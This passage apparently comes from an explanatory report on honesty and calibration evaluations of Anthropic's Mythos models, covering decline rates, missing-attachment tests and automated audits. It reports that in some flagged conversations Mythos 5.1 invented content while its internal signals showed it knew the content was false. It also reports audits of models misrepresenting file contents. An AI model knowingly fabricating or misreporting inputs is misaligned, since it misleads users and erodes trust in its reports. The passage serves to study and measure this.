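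Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 but had about the same net score. If nothing else changed between the models, its additional answers must have been right about half the time, which is what a somewhat lower threshold for answering would produce. Mythos 5 might have served a user better if they needed an answer to be at least 75% likely to be right.

Anthropic also used a second model to translate Mythos 5.1's internal signals into words. In some conversations already flagged as concerning, Mythos 5.1 made something up while its internal signals indicated that the content was invented. Most of these conversations came from an early version of the model, and because they were selected from flagged conversations, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. But they are examples of the model making claims it could identify as false, which Anthropic had been training its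 models to avoid since Claude 3.

The figures for version 5.1 cannot be assumed to hold for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The change from 5 to 5.1 shows that a single update can shift the balance between declining and answering. Good results on factual questions also may not extend to other kinds of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an expert exercise's finding that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" when it helped with research.

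### Tests of declining on long documents

Anthropic's recent tests cover the honesty half of this question in detail. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that lacked something the model needed, such as an attachment the user mentioned but didn't include. An honest model should point out the gap. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material in 93.8% of cases, the highest rate in the comparison, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model.

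A model that always claimed something was missing would score 100% on this test. To detect Claude 2.1's fault, a tester would instead have to attach a document that contains the answer and count how often the model says the answer is missing. The system card for Mythos 5.1 lists only one long-context test, the programming benchmark ProgramBench, which doesn't measure this.

Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 comes somewhat closer. In about 4,100 investigations, other models probed its behaviour, and one measure was how often and how badly it misrepresented the contents of files or other inputs. Mythos 5.1 did significantly better on this measure than earlier models. However, inventing a contract clause and falsely saying that a clause is missing could both count against a model, and the audit combines them into one score. The score could therefore improve if a model invented fewer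 clauses but overlooked just as many.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili used Balzac's novels to test Claude 4.5 Haiku and scored missed facts separately from invented answers, but they counted declined and wrong answers together as missed facts.
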